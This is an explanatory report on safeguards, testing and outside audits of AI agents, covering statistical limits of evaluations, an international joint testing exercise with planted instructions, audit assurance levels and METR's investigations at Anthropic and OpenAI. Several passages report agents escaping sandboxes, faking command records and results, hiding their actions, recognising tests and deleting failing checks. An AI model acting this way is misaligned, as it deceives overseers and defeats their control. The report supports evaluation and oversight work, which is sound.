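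Certification could even make matters worse by attracting the agent makers who most need to look trustworthy. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

If a hospital can always roll back an agent's bad purchase, its staff have less reason to watch the agent, and the supplier bears the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of each loss. A supplier might also reasonably refuse to take back opened boxes of gloves.

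Casper and Mindermann report that attribution has made the most progress since Chan and colleagues wrote. Companies increasingly give agents their own credentials, and China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where users could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certification. Methods for detecting and repairing harm are less mature, and monitoring mostly takes place inside individual systems. Compliance is also uneven, and some popular agents ignore robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should leave alone.

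### What the frameworks leave open

When agents from several organisations work together, it becomes unclear who is responsible. Casper and Mindermann propose that whoever runs the layer coordinating the agents should keep a coherent log. That works when a hospital and an insurer share a platform, but on the open internet there may be no coordinator. Testing the agents together beforehand would help, but companies may not want to expose their products to one another.

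Supply chains are another weak point. Somebody can publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a trusted one, and agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The cyber agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, plain descriptions in a standard format, and an inventory of each product's software components. These measures work well for software that the hospital installs itself, but less well for a tool that runs on another company's server, because that company can change the tool without renaming it. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that current practice mostly treats tools as unchanging.

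Reviewers approving requests out of habit may be the hardest problem, because adding more approvals makes it worse. If the hospital lowered its threshold from £2,000 to £100, the manager might face 150 requests a day and soon start approving them without reading them. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable before. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, told NIST that users grow used to confirmation requests and stop reading them. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

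Microsoft proposes sending people only the decisions that are uncertain or have a large impact. Some evidence suggests this need not reduce oversight. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agents more often. However, companies that sell agents gain from fewer interruptions, and an interruption doesn't prove that the user caught the right mistake. The hospital could learn more from its own planted orders. If the manager missed several, the hospital could raise the threshold for routine supplies and have someone examine the remaining requests properly.

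Casper and Mindermann also acknowledge a more basic gap. Their safeguards deal with agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised, but not with agents that work exactly as built and effectively pursue the wrong goal.

### Guidance or law?

Voluntary guidance has advantages in a field that changes this quickly. An agency can revise guidance in months, while a law requiring a person to approve every payment could be obsolete or harmful before it took effect. Guidance can also gain some force if buyers write it into contracts or courts refer to it.

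But the events of 2026 suggest that companies lack incentives more than advice. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that market incentives alone were not enough to get companies to use them. For example, OpenAI already had a tool for monitoring its tests, but staff did not stop the test when the tool raised an alert.

The EU's AI Act contains binding versions of several safeguards. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, give deployers enough information to interpret their output, and allow a person to override them or use a "stop" button. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. An agent that ranked emergency patients would probably qualify, while one that ordered gloves probably wouldn't, even if it could spend £20,000 a week. The Act doesn't specify exactly how to build the log or the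 button, which seems sensible because technical standards can supply those details and be updated as agents change.

Whether a safeguard needs a law depends partly on who benefits from it. The hospital would lose money if its agent overspent, so it has good reason to limit the agent's spending and may need only guidance. An agent ID or a prompt incident report mostly benefits other people, while the company that provides it bears the cost and perhaps the embarrassment. Chan and colleagues expect that holding companies accountable for incidents will take some government intervention. They make a similar case for intervention when merchants resist rollbacks, and point out that American law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

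## How is an AI agent tested, and what can a test show?

An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether a payment system blocks an order of £2,001. Measuring how often an agent makes mistakes takes much longer, because it may handle the same task differently each time. Testers therefore give the agent many tasks in a copy of its working environment, count the failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could still be.

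The closest thing to an international testing procedure is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed in July by NAAIMES, the network of government testing institutes. It covers tests of models, not agents, although NAAIMES notes that many of the same practices apply to both. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) provides some of the guidance on agents that NAAIMES's document omits.

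### From a claim to a set of tasks

The claim that a scheduler "is safe" is too broad to test. A laboratory could instead test whether this version of the hospital's scheduler, handling outpatient referrals in English with write access to the calendar, changes the wrong patient's booking in fewer than 1% of cases. NAAIMES recommends that testers define what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they start. It also recommends that someone review and approve the plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

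The test tasks should resemble the agent's real work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests listing the kinds of case the system will handle and choosing a suitable number of each. For the scheduler, these might include routine referrals, urgent ones, referrals with no date of birth, and letters with a hidden instruction to cancel other bookings. Ready-made test sets are cheaper, but the model may have seen the answers in training, and few public sets cover agent safety.

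Testers also have to hold some tasks back. If the laboratory adjusts the scheduler's instructions until the scheduler does well on 1,000 mock referrals, its score on those referrals partly reflects the adjustments. NAAIMES calls tuning and scoring on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration and 70–80% for tuning, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the final run. That could leave about 300 of the 1,000 referrals for the final score. A laboratory that tests the product exactly as the hospital will use it has less to tune and can hold back more.

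### A copy of the hospital

The test environment should give the agent the tools, memory, filters and permissions it will have in real use, but keep it away from live systems. This year's intrusions showed what can happen when that isolation fails. An unrealistic environment can also distort the results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated search tool for GitHub, a code-sharing site, that didn't accept some of the search terms that work on the real site. Agents often used those terms anyway. In hacking tests from the same exercise, faults such as missing files turned up in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of another's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

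The laboratory then keeps everything it can constant, including the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them. It should also record which company runs the model, because NAAIMES warns that the same model can differ materially in capability between providers. Some settings affect one model more than another. In the hacking tests, one model did worse at temperatures above 0.85 (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is), while the other was less sensitive. The choice of task set affected success more than any setting did.

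### Once or every time

Running each task only once can hide how much an agent's results vary. In the hacking tests, two models tried every task ten times. In a set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts but failed them on others, and the other model did the same on 39.

A tester can count the tasks that an agent solves at least once in ten attempts, or only those it solves all ten times. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it has only about a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. Counting a single success suits a hacking test, because an attacker may need only one. The hospital will send the scheduler similar referrals every day, so it needs to know how consistently the scheduler handles them.

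Kelly and colleagues, a group of Google researchers, measured the difference between answering a question correctly once and doing so consistently in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), though they tested models, not agents. The exam has 544 elementary questions, some with images, covering 20 basic abilities, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. They report that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When those models had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86%. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so their figures don't give an error rate for everyday questions. The figures do show that a single-try score can make a model look more consistent than it is, even on questions that people find easy.

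### Scoring actions as well as outcomes

The scheduler might book the right appointment after opening 20 other patients' records, or say it had sent the patient a confirmation when it hadn't. A tester who looked only at the calendar would miss both problems. The Singapore institute recommends scoring both the result and the steps that led to it, and checking whether the agent did what it claims to have done. If the agent has a fixed procedure, the tester can compare its tool calls with the intended sequence. An agent that chooses its own steps may reach the right result by an unexpected route, so it makes more sense to check milestones, such as whether the calendar ended up correct and nobody else's booking changed.

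People are the most reliable judges of these records but are slow, and fixed rules work only for clear-cut questions, so testers often use another language model as a judge. In the joint exercise, one judge model disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient than the annotators. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judge models counted it as a pass.

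### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the scheduler handles all 300 reserved referrals without changing a wrong booking. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

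| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 10 |

A group of hospitals that handled 100,000 referrals could therefore see up to 1,000 wrong changes without contradicting the laboratory's result. This 1% rate is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If a judge model catches only 70% of failures, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4% even when the judge passes all 300 runs.

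When a test produces many failures, the tester can report a range. The scheduler booked 970 of 1,000 mock referrals correctly, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 96% to 98%. NAAIMES asks testers to report such a range or another measure of uncertainty, but doesn't prescribe a formula.

Longer tasks require an agent to be more reliable at each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a task of 50 independent steps without an error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To finish 99% of these tasks without an error, it would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time, or make roughly one mistake in 5,000 steps.

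### When the runs are not independent

Tests of agents often break the assumption that runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 referrals, each repeated ten times. If the scheduler always does the same thing with a given referral, the repeats add no information. The laboratory then has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Most cases fall in between. A common way to estimate the equivalent number of independent runs is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar the results are for the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten runs per task and a ρ of 0.5, 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, so the bound rises to about 5.5%. Different referrals can also fail together, for instance if they all come from a clinic whose letters the model misreads.

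The joint exercise found a similar limit in practice. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, and ten attempts were not significantly better than five. A laboratory that can do more runs will usually learn more from new tasks than from repeating the same ones.

Dependence between steps also changes the calculation for long tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on average could finish anywhere between 50% and 99% of its 50-step tasks without an error. It would finish 50% if no task contained two errors, and 99% if all the errors fell in the same 1% of tasks. An agent may also notice a mistake and repair it. Testing whole tasks is therefore better than multiplying scores for individual steps.

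### Nine institutes test agents together

Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission took part in the joint exercise. The United States was the only one of the network's ten members that did not. The network published the first results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and the full report does not name the models tested.

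Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent had to refuse outright. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a planted instruction. A third kind of request was vague or carried a hidden risk, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. In the last two kinds of task, the request itself was harmless, so the agent had to avoid the danger without refusing.

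One agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The other passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. In an earlier exercise that tested conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%. Seah and colleagues think agents may be harder to make safe, but the two exercises used different models and tasks.

These pass rates do not measure how often agents did harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a legitimate request or being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The test also had only 156 tasks, each run once. At that size, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

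The Farsi results show how incompetence can look like safety. When the user was harmless, both agents did better in Farsi than in English, even on tasks with planted instructions. The Canadian institute, which analysed these results, suspects that the agents were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

Britain led the hacking tests. Doubling the amount of text the models could process in each attempt produced almost no extra successes, but the researchers caution that this may not hold for more capable models. Today's agents are far more capable than those tested, so the exercise's lessons about method are now more useful than its scores.

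### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the whole network, including the United States, published a statement on how to evaluate AI. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out eight principles. Testers should:

- set clear objectives in advance
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- choose test conditions that fit the question, such as whether it concerns a model's best performance or its ordinary performance
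- check quality when designing the test and again when looking at the results
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- take steps to make results valid beyond the test, and say how uncertain they are
- consider different languages and cultures.

None of this specifies a number of runs, an acceptable failure rate or how much access a tester should have. NIST (2026) called the consensus preliminary. The members also left open whether every test needs a theory of how harm would occur, what to prioritise when money is short, what to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems as opposed to models.

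The question about whole systems matters most for agents, because the hospital is buying a scheduler, not just the model inside it. The network's July procedure did not settle it either, but AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says its next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Canada's institute has since argued for publishing as much as possible, except details that would help people misuse a model or get around its safeguards.

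### Singapore pairs deployers with testers

Singapore has gone further in bringing outside testers into real organisations. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions, and the deployers included banks, a hospital and an airport. Each tester had to examine the whole application as well as the model (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent, so the pilot's findings apply more to chatbots and document tools than to agents.

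Many of the 17 projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, which is a manageable number, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be around 1% even if every test were passed. In 13 of the projects, testers struggled to find or create suitable test data.

The foundation advises testers to focus on the risks that matter for the particular application and to expect to create much of their own data. It also advises them to look inside the application and to have people check any language model they use as a judge.

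A project at Changi General Hospital shows why it helps to test an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. The hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends how to monitor the patient afterwards. The initial approach was to compare the final output with an expert's answer. The testing firm, Softserve, then added separate checks on whether the model had extracted the right facts and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the standard medical guideline. If a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could see which step had failed. Both checks ran on ordinary code, so they didn't depend on a judge model. The hospital still needed medical experts to decide what counted as a serious error. A general score for summaries may weight every fact equally, but a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary useless.

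The pilot led to a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The scheme introduces deployers to testers, who then have three months to complete the work and write a case study. Despite its name, it doesn't provide a sealed environment for tests. One of its published cases, listed in the AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI assurance work in the real world*, is a test of AI agents for a real estate business.

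The rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* keep test results confidential between deployer and tester, and taking part brings no regulatory certainty. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to join, and the published case studies can teach others how to test. But a patient or a rival hospital can't learn from the case studies how well a product performed. Singapore has since announced an accreditation programme for testers.

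### Why a good result can mislead

The rule of three applies only if the tasks in the test resemble those the agent will meet later. Real referrals may contain scanned handwriting, local abbreviations or two languages in the same letter. Attackers are a special problem because they choose the task. If one hidden instruction in 10,000 fools the scheduler, a random test of 300 instructions has a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can put it in every letter. Testers therefore also use red-teaming, a deliberate search for ways to make the agent fail. It can reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

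A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now do this more often and also exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. To exploit a loophole, a model might find the answers online or delete a check it is failing.

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, which can make it look worse or better than it is. In the joint exercise, one agent agreed to create a fake identity and submit an official application with it, but described the task as an exercise and warned against doing such things irresponsibly. If it would have refused in real life, the test made it look worse than it was. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look better than it is. NAAIMES asks testers to report anything a model says that suggests it has recognised a test, but warns that a model may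 recognise one without saying so. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Even an accurate result can soon go out of date. The developer may update the model, the hospital may connect a new tool, or the company that runs the model may change its settings. The Singapore institute recommends keeping a set of tasks to run again after changes, deciding in advance what should trigger a new test, and monitoring the system in use. The laboratory should add new tasks from time to time, or the developer may tune the agent to the old ones. An audit of the developer should check whether it reliably retests after each update, because that depends on how the company is run.

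The hospital still has to decide what result is good enough. The Singapore institute suggests comparing a system with its earlier versions, with similar products or with people doing the same job. If the hospital's clerks make a wrong change in 2% of cases, a scheduler with a failure rate below 1% could be an improvement. For failures that are unacceptable, the institute wants developers to fix every case a test finds and then test again.

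But no number of clean runs can prove that a failure will never happen. To support a claim that the scheduler makes at most one wrong change in 100,000 referrals, the laboratory would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure. It would be much easier to remove the scheduler's permission to change other patients' bookings, and then check that the calendar blocks the scheduler when it tries to change one.

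## How does an outside audit of an AI company work?

The hospital can test its scheduler and limit what it may do, but cannot look inside the company that trained the underlying model. An outside auditor can, if the company cooperates. The auditor compares the company's claims about safety and security with evidence that the public never sees, then publishes a conclusion that the public can use. Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed plan for such audits. Two investigations by METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, show how much access companies have given so far.

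### What a test of one model misses

A frontier developer usually has many models. Besides the one behind the hospital's scheduler, it may have unfinished versions, research models that only staff use, and variants with different safeguards for particular customers. An auditor could test the best-known model perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that the auditor treats one part as representative of the whole.

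The model an auditor tests may be the safest one the company has, or its settings may change after the test. Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may do harmful work when it controls a long chain of tools. A company may also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

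Audits can easily overlook the models a company uses internally. An auditor who tested only products on sale would have learned little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because those agents ran mostly on an unreleased model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents broke out of sandboxes, made up results and tried to hide what they had done.

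Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk. The checks in the last column are illustrations:

| Risk | Example | What an auditor might check besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Someone uses the model for a cyberattack | How quickly staff act on reports of abuse |
| Unintended behaviour | An agent pursues the wrong goal and damages somebody's property | Who can stop an internal test, and whether anyone ever has |
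| Information security | Someone steals the model or its users' data | Which employees can copy the weights |
| Emergent social phenomena | People become addicted to a chatbot, or it facilitates self-harm | What the company does with complaints |

In each category, the auditor verifies the company's claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The auditor examines computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a company's chips have done more work than its listed projects account for, it may have an undeclared model, or its managers may not know what their staff are running. Governance includes who can approve a release, what happens after an alert and whether employees feel able to object. At OpenAI, for example, staff let an evaluation continue after an alert, which auditors would not have predicted from any test of the model.

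### From scope to expiry

Suppose the developer of the scheduler's model claims that it runs every hacking test in an environment without internet access. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic wrongly believed that some of its own tests ran without internet access.

The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope, which here is every hacking test in the past six months, including those run by contractors. Leaving out the contractors' tests would make the audit cheaper, but several of the year's intrusions happened in tests that involved a contractor. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something important.

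Next, the auditor needs criteria, because "no connection" could mean several things. In this case, the environment must block all outgoing traffic, an engineer must check the block before each run, and an alert must stop the run within ten minutes. Criteria can come from laws, international standards, industry practice or the company's own promises. No detailed and generally accepted set exists for frontier AI, so auditors have to write some of their own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to settle the criteria before anyone sees the results, as they would with a test plan.

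The auditor then asks for the list of test runs, network logs, past incident reports, records of computing use and interviews with the engineers. If the company refuses any of this without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company (an "adverse inference"), as auditors do in other fields.

The company lists 900 runs. The auditor first checks the computing records for runs missing from the list, then picks 60 runs at random and compares each one's network log with the criteria. The auditor also sets up a few new runs with a harmless program that tries to reach an outside address, and asks the engineers what they do when they are in a hurry.

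The auditor finds no problems in 57 of the 60 runs. In the other three, all in a contractor's environment, the log shows an open connection. The company sees a draft and objects. It proves that a second firewall blocked the traffic in one of the three runs, so the auditor drops that run from the finding. It also argues that the open connections in the other two did no harm because no agent used them. That may be true, but the claim was that there was no connection, so the finding stands and the auditor records the objection. Brundage and colleagues want readers to be able to see what a company disputed and how the auditor responded, and they suggest arbitration if the two can't agree.

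Two failures in 60 is about 3%, but with a sample this small, the true share could be as high as about 10%, or around 90 of the 900 runs. The auditor can therefore conclude that the claim is false and give a rough upper limit on the number of failures.

The final report should state the audit's scope, anything left out, the level of assurance, and the conclusions with the reasoning behind them. The company's board and executives get the full version, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public gets a summary or a redacted copy.

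The report also needs to state when its findings stop applying. The auditor examined only the contractors, software and approval procedure in place at the time. If the company later hires a new contractor, nobody has checked that contractor's environment, but a reader of the report would assume somebody had. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to become invalid or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. A fixed expiry date also helps because it covers changes that nobody noticed or reported.

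### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade outside audits by how far they can be trusted, which depends on what the company let the auditor see. The levels apply to companies that keep their models' weights private, since open-weight models raise different problems.

The levels depend partly on how much of a model the auditor can examine. With black-box access, the auditor sends the model requests and reads its responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives full access, including to the weights.

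| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on trust | What auditors might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents and interviews | Nearly everything the company says, including how it trained the model | In three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
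| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, safety documents, decision records and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | They repeated the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure for this product |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
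| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, inspections without notice and several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has a completely new way to cheat | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to evade them |

The audit of the hacking tests was roughly at AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor would probably have read the company's policy on isolating tests, spoken to whoever enforces it and found nothing obviously wrong. At AAL-3, the auditor would have seen each run as it happened. An AAL-4 team would also have searched for tests the company had hidden, and might have taken chips apart to look for tampering.

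The two lower levels are better at finding mistakes than lies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call AAL-1 an audit because it is so limited. They still recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI because it provides more assurance than a company's word alone. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. That group could be defined as companies that have had a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year.

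They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at higher levels, though they call these figures very uncertain. A large developer could easily afford any of these, so cost probably isn't what keeps companies at the lower levels.

### Why levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. The main difficulty is ruling out deception. An auditor can check a training run that the company has declared, but it is much harder to show that there were no undeclared runs.

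One approach, compute accounting, matches the work done by a company's chips to known projects. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips running around the clock and can account for 97% of their time. The remaining 3% comes to 72,000 chip-hours a day, or about 6.5 million in three months. That gap could conceal a substantial training run, or it could be idle time and bad bookkeeping. To tell the difference, auditors would need records that the company can't secretly change, and eventually hardware that reliably reports its own use. Brundage and colleagues describe compute accounting as technically challenging, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing use largely on trust.

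White-box access creates a security problem too, because an auditor who can examine the weights might leak them. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tested a possible solution with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The tester runs an evaluation inside a sealed area of a chip, which hides the company's model from the tester and the tester's questions from the company. So far, they have tried it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

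The people and institutions needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't ready either. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors on long contracts, paid by someone other than the company, and an oversight body that can inspect their work. AAL-4 would probably need governments to take part, because it could be used to check an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend trying parts of both levels now, since waiting for a treaty would leave no time to develop the tools.

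### METR at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. A large speedup could lead to dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which includes a German translation of METR's report, they received data on how Anthropic trains its models and how much computing power it devotes to each kind of training, along with test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. They also interviewed employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and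 free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Much of the evidence came from an index Anthropic uses to combine benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

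METR was confident that the company had not simply accelerated its spending on computing power. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it was very unsure of that number. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, because employees had answered quickly and a programmer who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

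METR could not have produced its figure without inside access. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, one of its public models, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

But readers can't check the result. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's statement that it had seen no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over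 the next 12 months. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. The details were also commercially sensitive, and an outsider can't tell which reason for withholding them mattered more.

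METR also criticised the company's own account of the risks. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though probably not yet twice as fast. In a separate review in November, METR said the August report had understated the acceleration. The two estimates do not cover quite the same period, since METR also had data on models that finished training later. In May, METR (2026) had already written that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

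The criticism was about more than wording, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

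The author judges that the assessment comes closest to AAL-2. It lasted almost three months and drew on computing records and interviews, as AAL-2 requires. But it covered only one question, so it was not an audit of Anthropic's safeguards or security.

### METR at OpenAI

METR had much less time to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

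OpenAI provided about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

On their first visit, the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected with a keyword search. In their drafts, they pointed out what was missing, so OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. To check how complete it was, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had sent it. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to check for missing evidence, although the messages had also come from OpenAI.

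The records were not entirely reliable. Some agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the records contained at least one such fake. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more convincing ones.

The volume of material was an even bigger problem. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The reviewing agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they tended to accept the attacking agents' own view of what they were doing. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian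 Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Auditors at AAL-3 would depend on automated monitoring for years at a time, so this weakness needs fixing before anyone relies on such monitoring.

OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed METR's report to include at most 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where the text notes otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR corrected errors and changed the emphasis and tone. METR stands by its findings, but admits that some of its decisions were affected by the concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct facts and add context at set points, under controls that prevent it from influencing the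 conclusions.

The Indian Express criticised the arrangement because OpenAI had dictated the terms and kept the scope narrow. The arrangement also fell short of what METR had called for shortly before, in July, when it said outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. Without the training data, the investigators could describe what the agents did but could say little about why OpenAI's training had produced that behaviour.

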